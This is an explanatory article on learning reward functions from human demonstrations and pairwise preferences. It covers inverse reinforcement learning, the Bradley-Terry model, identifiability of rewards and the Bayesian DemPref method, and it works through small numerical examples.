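# Learning reward functions from demonstrations and preferences combined

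## How do demonstrations and preferences each define a reward?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out what a person wants from evidence the person supplies. It produces a reward function, which is a rule that scores states, actions or whole behaviours by how well they match what the person wants. A robot or software agent can then search for behaviour that scores well. Two common kinds of evidence are demonstrations and preferences. A demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour that a person produces, say by driving a car or steering a robot arm through a task. A preference, or comparison, is a person's judgement about which of two behaviours they are shown is better. Researchers developed separate methods for each kind of evidence, and since the late 2010s some have used both to estimate a single reward function.

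The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state (for a robot arm, the positions of its joints and of nearby objects) and takes an action, such as a motor command. The environment's dynamics then determine the next state, either deterministically, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result, or stochastically, with some element of chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. Reinforcement learning algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Normally a programmer supplies the reward function, but in reward learning it is unknown and has to be learned.

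Much of the work in robotics narrows the unknown down by assuming that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as the distance to the nearest person. Adding up each feature along a trajectory gives a list of totals, Φ(ξ), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Learning the reward now means learning the weights w. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) described taxi routes in Pittsburgh by 22 such totals, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still uses a linear reward, scoring a robot arm carrying coffee by its distance from a laptop, its height above the table, its distance from a person and how upright it holds the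 cup. A linear reward can be right only if the feature list covers what the person cares about. When it doesn't, or when nobody can write the list, researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

For many everyday tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation of the goal often leads to behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy anyone.

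In practice, people design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors were willing to describe how they arrived at their rewards. In all eight cases, they wrote a linear reward and then kept changing its weights or features until the trained car drove acceptably.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured how well such tuning goes. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a craft must touch down between two flags. Five participants saw only the total reward their weights gave each example landing. They changed the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of runs. The other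 six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with an expert's preferences, and their agents reached 63%. The groups were small, so the gap is imprecise (the standard errors are 20 and 18 points). Still, the unaided participants mostly failed, even though they were specialists and had been given the right features.

### Rewards from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning uses demonstrations directly, by training a policy to copy the demonstrated actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would explain those actions. Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward is a compact and transferable description of a task, and that an agent that has it can compute a new policy when the environment changes.

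IRL is ill-posed because, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. One is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. Several sensible rewards can also fit the same data. Ramachandran and Amir show a four-state world in which three quite different rewards, each high in a different state, all explain the same expert policy.

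Maximum-entropy IRL, the method of Ziebart and colleagues, deals with this by modelling the demonstrator as a noisy chooser. It starts from a requirement that earlier methods had already used: on average, the learned behaviour should produce the same feature totals as the demonstrations. If the true reward is linear in those features, the learner then earns as much true reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. But many probability distributions over trajectories meet the requirement. The method takes the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most spread-out one, because any other would favour some trajectories for reasons that the feature totals do not support. In a deterministic environment that distribution has an exponential form:

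$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} \exp(\beta R(\xi'))}$$

Here Ξ is the set of all possible trajectories, and β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person's choices follow the reward (Ziebart and colleagues omit it, which is equivalent to setting it to 1). P(ξ | w) is proportional to exp(βR), so trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e^β. A clumsy demonstration therefore has a low but nonzero probability, so a few mistakes do not rule out the true reward.

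The algorithm fits the weights w by maximizing the probability of the observed demonstrations. Each step moves w by the difference between the demonstrated feature totals and the totals expected under the current w. If the demonstrators kept further from obstacles than expected under the current weights, the weight on clearance goes up. The algorithm stops when the demonstrated and expected totals match.

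Ziebart and colleagues tested this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, the route their model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The fastest route shared 72.4%, and the rival IRL methods fell in between. The margin is modest, but the data came from working drivers with their own habits and errors rather than from simulated experts.

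Bayesian IRL keeps every candidate reward in play. Ramachandran and Amir begin with a prior, a probability for each reward function before any data, and update it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid D) \propto P(D \mid w)\,P(w)$$

where D is the set of demonstrations. The output is a probability distribution over rewards, so the learner knows how uncertain it still is. For choosing a policy, Ramachandran and Amir proved that it is enough to average the rewards under this distribution and plan for the average: that policy has the smallest expected loss.

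Their likelihood, P(D | w), gives each action a probability proportional to exp(αQ\*), where Q\* is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, and α has the same role as β. An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows how this model of the demonstrator differs from the trajectory formula. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The trajectory formula gives each route a probability of one third. The action formula splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

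Maximum entropy and Bayesian methods can be combined, however, because the first model how people produce demonstrations and the second describe what the learner infers from them, a posterior distribution over rewards. A learner can use the maximum entropy trajectory formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, as current robotics work such as *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does.

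### Rewards from preferences

The standard model for comparisons is older than reinforcement learning. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired judgements. Applied to trajectories, it gives the probability that a person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ as

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}}$$

Dividing through by the numerator shows that only the difference in reward matters. With β = 1, a difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

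Fitting the reward means minimising the cross-entropy loss over all the answers collected:

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\xi_2 \succ \xi_1)\right]$$

If the person chose ξ₁, then μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0; for a tie, both are one half. The loss on an answer is 0.05 if the reward function gave the chosen option a 95% chance, but 3 if it gave that option a 5% chance, so confident errors dominate the fit. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the answers, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes. Ziebart and colleagues apply the same principle to demonstrations.

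Christiano and colleagues showed that this method works at scale. Their reward function was a neural network, their segments were video clips one to two seconds long, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. As the contractors answered, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy to maximise the current reward estimate. Training a policy on a fitted reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

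Christiano and colleagues also modified the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that 10% of answers were random. Under the plain model, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the reward gap grows, but people make mistakes at some constant rate even on easy questions.

### One model, two choice sets

Set side by side, the trajectory formula for demonstrations and the Bradley-Terry formula have the same numerator. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this resemblance into a general framework. Any piece of feedback, they propose, is a choice c from some choice set C, the options that the person could have picked, and the person chooses approximately in line with the reward:

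$$P(c \mid w, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R(c'))}$$

Only C differs between the formulas for comparisons and demonstrations. For a comparison, C contains the two trajectories on the screen, and for a demonstration, it is Ξ, the set of all trajectories the person could have produced. Some feedback, such as a spoken instruction or a press of the off switch, isn't itself a trajectory, so Jeon and colleagues add a mapping from each such option to the robot behaviour it stands for. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses the framework to relate six kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons.

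The two choice sets also differ in that a comparison's options are explicit, because the robot displayed them, while a demonstration's are implicit, and the researcher assumes that the person considered all of Ξ. Under that assumption, a demonstration provides a lot of information, because the person has chosen from more options than any robot could show. But the assumption can also mislead the learner. For example, if a person's hands cannot produce the smoothest motion, the formula still counts that motion as a rejected option, and the learner wrongly treats its absence as evidence that the person did not want it.

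In this framework, β measures how strongly a person's choices favor options with higher reward. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, so the choice carries no information about the reward. As β approaches infinity, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1. Negative values describe someone who tends to pick bad options. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from an old idea in economics, that people settle for a good enough option instead of finding the best. If we fix how far short of the best reward a person falls on average and assume nothing else, the maximum-entropy distribution over choices is the formula above, and the size of the shortfall determines β.

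β multiplies R everywhere, so doubling the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot separate a person with strong wishes and a shaky hand from one with mild wishes and a steady hand. This is one reason why Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cap the length of w at 1 and give demonstrations a β of their own. Merker and colleagues go further and use a separate β for each feature, to represent a person who attends carefully to the laptop and hardly at all to the bystander.

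### Why the sum over demonstrations is hard

The Bradley-Terry denominator has two terms, while the denominator for a demonstration has one term for every possible trajectory. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the task. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion action sequences. The sum also changes with w, so the learner has to recompute it for each candidate reward.

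Ziebart and colleagues avoid this problem efficiently in small worlds. They work backwards from the end of the task, storing for each state the summed weight of everything that can follow it, and then forwards to count how often each state is visited. The amount of computation depends on the number of states, actions and time steps, not the number of trajectories. But this procedure needs a list of states and known dynamics. A robot arm has continuous joint angles, so the sum becomes an integral over all physically possible motions. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) calls estimating this integral the main computational challenge of the method.

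Researchers therefore approximate the sum. Ziebart and colleagues summed only over a smaller class of reasonably good routes. Others estimate the sum from sampled trajectories, or replace the reward near the demonstration with a simpler curve whose integral has a known formula. Bıyık and colleagues leave the sum out of their Bayesian update, which is exact only if the sum is the same for every w. It generally isn't, so the shortcut favours weights that give the demonstrated features a high score, even when those weights would score the alternatives just as highly.

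### When chance affects the outcome

The trajectory formula assumes that the demonstrator picks the whole trajectory. In a stochastic environment, the demonstrator picks only the actions, and their outcomes are partly random. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probability of its random outcomes, assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

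Gleave and Toyer (2022) show how that can go wrong in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent can take a slow path that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. On average the shortcut is worth about −50. But in the adjusted formula, the successful shortcut keeps half its weight, while the failed one gets almost none because its exponent is so negative. It is as if the agent could guarantee success by giving up a small amount of reward (log 2). If later rewards are discounted enough, the formula predicts that the agent takes the shortcut. A learner that relies on the formula may then explain a demonstrator's caution by a reward that the person does not hold.

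Maximum causal entropy IRL repairs the model by moving the choice back to single actions:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

Here r is the reward for one step, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that shrinks later rewards. The expectation 𝔼 averages over chance outcomes before the exponential is applied, so the −100 counts in full, weighted by its true probability. The policy π still makes random mistakes, but it cannot choose the chance outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the change as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment's randomness. When the dynamics are deterministic, the equations reduce to the trajectory formula. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't need this change because both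 trajectories are already complete when the person sees them.

### A three-trajectory example

In a toy example, a robot can move past an obstacle in three ways, each scored from 0 to 1 on speed and on clearance. Trajectory A is fast and grazes the obstacle, Φ = (1, 0). Trajectory B is fairly fast with a fair margin, Φ = (0.8, 0.8). Trajectory C is slow and keeps well away, Φ = (0, 1). The person's weights are one of three candidates: w1 = (1, 0) puts weight only on speed, w2 = (0.7, 0.7) weights both equally, and w3 = (0, 1) puts weight only on clearance. The reward of B under w2 is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12.

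| Candidate weights | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| w2 = (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 1.12 | 0.7 |
| w3 = (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Each candidate reward function assigns its highest reward to a different option. A demonstration here is a choice from {A, B, C}, so the denominator of its likelihood has three terms, while the denominator for a comparison of A with C has two.

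### What each signal lacks

A demonstration is limited by how well the person can perform the task. Bıyık and colleagues note that robot arms with many joints are often too difficult to operate by hand, and Christiano and colleagues add robots whose bodies are very unlike a human's. In such cases a person may recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. People may also want a robot to behave differently from how they behave themselves. Bıyık and colleagues cite 2017 research by Basu and colleagues, which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, even a perfect record of their driving would point to the wrong reward.

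Preferences are much easier for a person to give than demonstrations, but they carry much less information. An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. Picking out one of three equally likely weight vectors, as in the table, takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so no single comparison is guaranteed to identify the right one, even if the person never makes a mistake.

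## What does each signal reveal that the other does not?

The formulas for demonstrations and comparisons become simpler if the person never makes a mistake (the limit of infinite β), because each choice then puts a hard constraint on the reward. With a linear reward, choosing trajectory ξ⁺ when ξ⁻ was also available means that

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0$$

A comparison gives one inequality of this kind. A demonstration gives one for every other trajectory the person could have produced. The weight vectors that satisfy every inequality so far form the feasible reward region, and the smaller this region is, the more the learner knows. People make mistakes, and this noise can change which signal is more informative, but the noise-free case makes it easiest to see which rewards each signal rules out.

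### A wedge and a half-plane

In the three-trajectory example, the scores for speed and clearance were A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.8) and C = (0, 1). Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change any of the inequalities, so only its direction matters, and we can write w = (cos θ, sin θ). At θ = 0° the person cares only about speed, and at 90° only about clearance.

If the person demonstrates B, then B scores at least as high as A and at least as high as C:

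$$w\cdot(B-A) = -0.2\cos\theta + 0.8\sin\theta \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \tan\theta \ge 0.25 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \ge 14^\circ$$

$$w\cdot(B-C) = 0.8\cos\theta - 0.2\sin\theta \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \tan\theta \le 4 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \le 76^\circ$$

No w with a negative entry satisfies both inequalities, so what remains is a single wedge, 62° wide. If the person instead compares A with C and chooses C, the only constraint is

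$$w\cdot(C-A) = -\cos\theta + \sin\theta \ge 0$$

which holds from 45° to 225°. A learner that has both pieces of feedback keeps the overlap.

| Feedback | Directions left | Width | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of B | 14° to 76° | 62° | 17% |
| C preferred to A | 45° to 225° | 180° | 50% |
| Both | 45° to 76° | 31° | 9% |

The learner can conclude from the demonstration that the person values both speed and clearance, and neither more than four times as much as the other. It cannot tell which matters more. The comparison shows that clearance does, but on its own it would also fit a person who dislikes speed.

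Bıyık and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms, saying that demonstrations give coarse, high-level information and comparisons focus on single aspects of the reward. Jeon and colleagues illustrate it with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. When a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the answer can show that walking on the rug is bad, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration also rules out rewards that make the goal bad, because the person could have stopped short of it and didn't.

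Each additional piece of noise-free feedback either shrinks the feasible region or leaves it unchanged, but the region can remain large. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows this with a simulated person, Alice, who assigns values to three objects that an agent may meet on a three-lane road. The learner receives one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, all randomly generated and consistent with Alice's values. It must then estimate how much more Alice values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but the rewards that fit all six pieces of feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner cannot tell which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli recommend answering with the midpoint, 0.2, which limits the worst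 possible error to 0.82. Most reward learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible region, which could double the worst error here to 1.64.

### Five answers, twenty answers and unlimited answers

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the feasible region shrinks under each kind of feedback. Their small gridworld has two types of cell, white and grey, so w has two entries and the region is a wedge, as in the example above. They defined the region's volume as the share of the unit disk that satisfies every inequality. Besides demonstrations and comparisons, they studied emergency stops and corrections, in which a person improves on a trajectory the robot has just followed.

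Heatmaps of how often each weight vector stayed feasible, across random sets of five queries of each type, showed that demonstrations left the smallest feasible region, followed by comparisons, corrections and then emergency stops. Demonstrations narrow the region most because they contribute more inequalities. Each comparison, correction or stop contributes one, while a demonstration contrasts the chosen action with the alternatives at every state along the way.

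With unlimited feedback of a single type, the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Larian and colleagues write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the number of queries grows, but they did not observe this in their own tests. They tested budgets from one to 20 queries, with 100 random draws for each, and demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget. A single demonstration reduced the region to a sliver, and comparisons came close only from about 15 queries on. The reversal is therefore a result about unlimited feedback, at least when the comparisons are random.

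In an experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the learner picked each query to shrink the feasible region of rewards as much as possible. The experiment used gridworlds of 25 by 25 cells with three features, and ran ten queries for each of 50 true rewards. Demonstrations shrank the region most at the start but soon levelled off, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually shrank it further. A learner that could ask for either type ended with a smaller region than one restricted to demonstrations, and needed fewer queries than one restricted to comparisons. It also had lower regret (the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one) than the demonstrations-only learner on four new gridworlds.

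Repeated demonstrations become less informative fastest when they all start in the same place, because a competent person then does roughly the same thing each time. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that always requests the type of feedback with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. In three simulated tasks, it requested one demonstration and then almost exclusively comparisons. Which signal is more informative also depends on the environment. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a simple environment where demonstrations are more informative under some settings, but changing a few of those settings makes comparisons more informative.

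### When do unlimited comparisons beat unlimited demonstrations?

Larian and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller region of possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations. Every demonstration constraint ranks the best trajectory above another from the same start, and a comparison could produce the same constraint, so any reward that agrees with all comparisons also agrees with all demonstrations. Comparisons can also rank two trajectories when neither is the best or when they start in different places, which demonstrations never do directly.

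In the three-trajectory example, suppose the true direction of w is 60°, so the person ranks B first, C second and A last. The wedge stays at 14° to 76° however many times the person demonstrates B. A full set of comparisons includes C over A, which narrows the wedge to 45° to 76°.

However, "strictly" needs a condition. If an environment has one starting state and only two possible trajectories, a demonstration of the better one and a comparison of the two give the same inequality, so the two regions coincide. The same happens with more trajectories if they differ in only one feature, because knowing which is best reveals the sign of that feature's weight, which fixes the order of the rest. Larian and colleagues state the proposition without a condition in their main text, but their appendix requires that at least one true ranking not already follow from the demonstrations. Most realistic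 tasks have enough mediocre trajectories to satisfy this condition.

Ties for the best trajectory cause a different problem. Suppose that A and C are the only trajectories and the person likes them equally. Demonstrations of both would restrict w to the line where their rewards are equal. The comparisons in the proposition record only strict preferences, so they would not rule out any w. Letting people answer "equally good" would fix this.

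### Ambiguity that one environment cannot remove

Theorem 1 of the same paper concerns the uncertainty about w that remains after any amount of feedback, of any type, from a single environment. Such feedback constrains w only through differences between the feature totals of trajectories possible in that environment. If none of those differences has a component in some direction, the feedback can't constrain the weight in that direction.

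Suppose the robot also makes noise, and A, B and C are equally loud, so the third entry of every feature difference is zero. A person who hates noise and a person who loves it would give identical demonstrations and answers, but they would disagree in another building where the fast route is louder than the others. The proof of the theorem generalizes this example. It takes a direction that is perpendicular to every feature difference in the first environment but not to all of those in the second, and adds enough of it to the true weights to reverse a preference in the second environment. The resulting reward is wrong in the second environment even though it fits every demonstration and answer a person could give in the first.

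Larian and colleagues sampled 200 gridworlds of two by three cells to see how much the layout matters. In some layouts, optimal demonstrations alone narrowed the reward to a thin wedge, while in others they left a much larger region. Adding comparisons could have narrowed some of these regions further. The survey shows that what demonstrations reveal depends heavily on the layout, but it doesn't show how often the theorem's condition holds.

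The remedy is to collect feedback in several environments, and Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT, an algorithm for choosing them. It first selects a few environments that together can produce every inequality available in the training set, then selects feedback within them that covers those inequalities. The baseline drew the same amount of feedback at random across environments. They tested both methods on 50 layouts of GridWorld, a six-by-six grid, and 50 of LavaMiniGrid, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. For each task, they held back ten layouts to measure regret, and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

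With each type of feedback alone, HSCOT reached zero regret on the held-out layouts in GridWorld and came close to zero in LavaMiniGrid. The random baseline did substantially worse in GridWorld and left some regret with every type in LavaMiniGrid. Combining demonstrations with one other type also brought HSCOT's regret close to zero in both tasks. HSCOT needed fewer environments with demonstrations (4.3 on average in GridWorld and 5.5 in LavaMiniGrid) than with comparisons (6.3 and 7.5).

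These results support careful selection much more than mixing feedback types. Selected feedback of a single type had already removed nearly all the regret, so a second type had almost nothing left to improve. HSCOT also selects feedback using the true reward, which no robot knows, and it simulates a teacher who makes no mistakes. Its scores therefore show what the best possible selection could achieve, and a learner that has to guess which questions matter would do worse.

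The random baseline is closer to ordinary practice. Its comparisons did poorly in the lava task because two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, a problem that is not limited to this task. Most answers therefore carried no information about the weight for touching lava, which at −8 was by far the largest (the others were −2 for being next to lava, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 per step). Emergency stops, the weakest feedback in the earlier gridworld, did better here because they clustered at the moment before the agent entered the lava.

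### Changes to the reward that leave the data the same

All of this assumes a linear reward with the right features. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, drop that assumption and let the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state. They assume unlimited data and work out which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. No learner can distinguish between rewards related by such a change from that data.

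One such change is potential shaping. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state (zero for states that end the task), and replace the reward R with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

When this is added up along a complete trajectory, the h terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Suppose that, without discounting, a robot gets five extra points for entering a hallway and loses them when it leaves. A complete trip through the hallway earns the same total as before, so the demonstrator's behaviour does not change, and neither do comparisons of complete trips from the same start. But a short segment that enters the hallway and ends there keeps the five points, so comparisons of segments can reveal the difference.

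Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of segments determine the reward of every transition that can occur, if the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known β. The result is idealised, since the person would have to judge every possible pair, including single steps against empty clips. A learner can also plan correctly without getting potential shaping right, because shaping never changes which policies are optimal in any environment.

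A more harmful ambiguity involves chance. Suppose that an action leaves the floor dry or wet with equal probability. One reward gives +1 for dry and −1 for wet, and another gives 0 for both. The action is worth 0 on average under either reward, so a demonstrator who decides by average reward behaves the same way under both. In a building where the same action leaves the floor wet 90% of the time, it is worth −0.8 under the first reward and still 0 under the second. Comparisons can distinguish the two rewards, because a person can choose between a trajectory that ended dry and one that ended wet. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward learned from demonstrations could take essentially any value for actions whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state.

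Scale is the third kind of change. Doubling every reward doesn't change error-free demonstrations or comparisons. Errors can reveal the scale, because under the Bradley-Terry model they become rarer as the reward gap grows. With unlimited data, imperfect answers can therefore be more informative than perfect ones. But errors reveal the scale only if they follow that model and β is known, which it usually isn't.

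| Unlimited data | Does potential shaping change it? | Does moving reward between chance outcomes change it? | Does scale change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | No | No | No |
| Noisy demonstrations, β known | No | No | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, β known | Only if h differs between starting states | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of segments, β known | Yes | Yes | Yes |

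The table includes only noisy comparisons, so it does not show that demonstrations can sometimes reveal more than comparisons. Error-free comparisons give only a ranking, which can be too little when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes as good, middling and bad, and the robot must choose between a certain middling outcome and an even chance of good or bad. If the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, the safe action is better (0.9 against 0.5). If they are 1, 0.1 and 0, the gamble is better. The ranking is the same in both cases, but a demonstrator would choose differently, so the demonstration carries information that no number of error-free comparisons of the outcomes can supply.

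This does not contradict Proposition 1, which treats a demonstration as the best complete trajectory from its starting state. An expert's demonstration is the best trajectory in a deterministic environment, such as those Larian and colleagues tested. When chance affects outcomes, a good decision can turn out badly, so the proposition no longer describes what demonstrators do.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity that the other does not, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. They add that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest collecting data in several. Larian and colleagues give the same advice, based on the geometry of linear rewards.

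### Which states does the feedback cover?

Optimal demonstrations cover only the states that a good policy visits. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in other states is unconstrained, except that leaving the demonstrated states must not be better than staying in them. A learner watching an expert driver who never leaves the road can infer that driving into a ditch is no improvement, but not how bad the ditch is or what to do once the car is in it. Demonstrations do show where the good states are, which helps guide exploration.

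Comparisons can cover the missing states if the clips come from the agent's own behaviour. When a learned reward is too high in some state, a policy trained on it tends to go there. The mistake then appears in the clips, and a person can correct it by preferring another clip. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged clips of the agent in training, so their answers could correct such errors. Larian and colleagues' random baseline used comparisons of arbitrary trajectories, and the lava results show what happens when the clips seldom contain the serious mistake.

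Showing people bad behaviour is harder on a real robot. Merker and colleagues ran the comparisons for their user study in simulation because arbitrary motions are unsafe on a physical arm, and a safety filter would have let through only acceptable ones. They cite a position paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, which warns that reward models fitted to such filtered data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

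People can also neglect some features when giving demonstrations, and a learner that treats every detail as deliberate will draw false conclusions about those features. In simulations, Merker and colleagues identified the neglected features, discarded what the demonstrations implied about them, and used comparisons to set their weights instead. They also pushed the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. After five comparisons, their method scored 13% higher on the true reward than a standard learner that kept all the evidence from the demonstrations. Correcting only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence.

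## How are both combined in one belief about the reward?

Bayes' rule can combine demonstrations and comparisons in one belief about the reward. The learner multiplies its prior by the likelihood of each demonstration and each answer to a comparison question, then rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a method for teaching robots based on this idea. Bıyık and colleagues later changed how the robot picks its questions and added a rule for when to stop asking.

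### The steps of DemPref

First, the person demonstrates the task once or a few times. The robot turns these demonstrations into an initial belief about the weights:

$$b^0(w) \propto P(w)\prod_{\xi^D} P(\xi^D \mid w)$$

P(w) is the prior, which is uniform over all weight vectors of length at most 1, and the product runs over the demonstrations ξᴰ. The robot then generates a query Q, usually a pair of trajectories, and asks which one the person prefers. The answer q updates the belief:

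$$b^{i+1}(w) \propto P(q_i \mid Q_i, w)\, b^i(w)$$

The robot uses the new belief to choose the next query, and the process ends when no query is worth the trouble of answering.

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the demonstrations and answers are all independent given w. This assumption fails if a person demonstrates a wide turn to make up for an earlier tight one. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for answers, so the same difference in reward counts fifty times as much in an answer as in a demonstration.

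Because w can take infinitely many values, the program represents the belief by a set of sampled weight vectors. This is practical for the handful of weights in these experiments. Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that Bayesian learning becomes infeasible with many parameters, so neural network reward models need other methods.

### The three trajectories again

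Take the earlier example, with β = 2 for both signals and a prior of one third for each candidate. The person first demonstrates B, the compromise between speed and clearance. Under w1, which values only speed, the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0, so

$$P(B \mid w_1) = \frac{e^{1.6}}{e^{2} + e^{1.6} + e^{0}} = \frac{4.95}{13.34} \approx 0.37$$

The robot then asks the person to choose between A and C, and the person chooses C.

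| Candidate | Prior | Probability of demonstrating B | Belief after the demonstration | Probability of choosing C over A | Belief after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1, speed only | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| w2, both equally | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| w3, clearance only | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

The demonstration raises the probability of w2 but doesn't distinguish w1 from w3. Both give B a reward of 0.8 and the other two trajectories rewards of 1 and 0, so they would remain tied after any number of demonstrations of B. A single answer comparing A and C makes w3 about seven times as likely as w1. It leaves the probability of w2 at 0.42, because a person with those weights would be equally likely to choose A or C.

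With infinite β, the demonstration of B would have ruled out w3 altogether. At β = 2, w3 ends up as the favourite.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty is left, and is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Here it starts at 1.58 bits, falls to 1.56 after the demonstration and to 1.29 after the answer to the comparison. The comparison reduced it far more than the demonstration did, which is unusual. This happened because the demonstration here is a noisy choice among only three trajectories, while a real one is a choice among an enormous number.

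The table uses the full likelihood. DemPref simplifies it by leaving out the denominator for demonstrations, which would make the belief after the demonstration 0.26, 0.49 and 0.26 and overstate the probability of w2.

### Which question should the robot ask?

Finding the best sequence of questions, where each question may depend on earlier answers, is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently. DemPref instead chooses questions greedily, picking the one that looks best now without considering what might follow.

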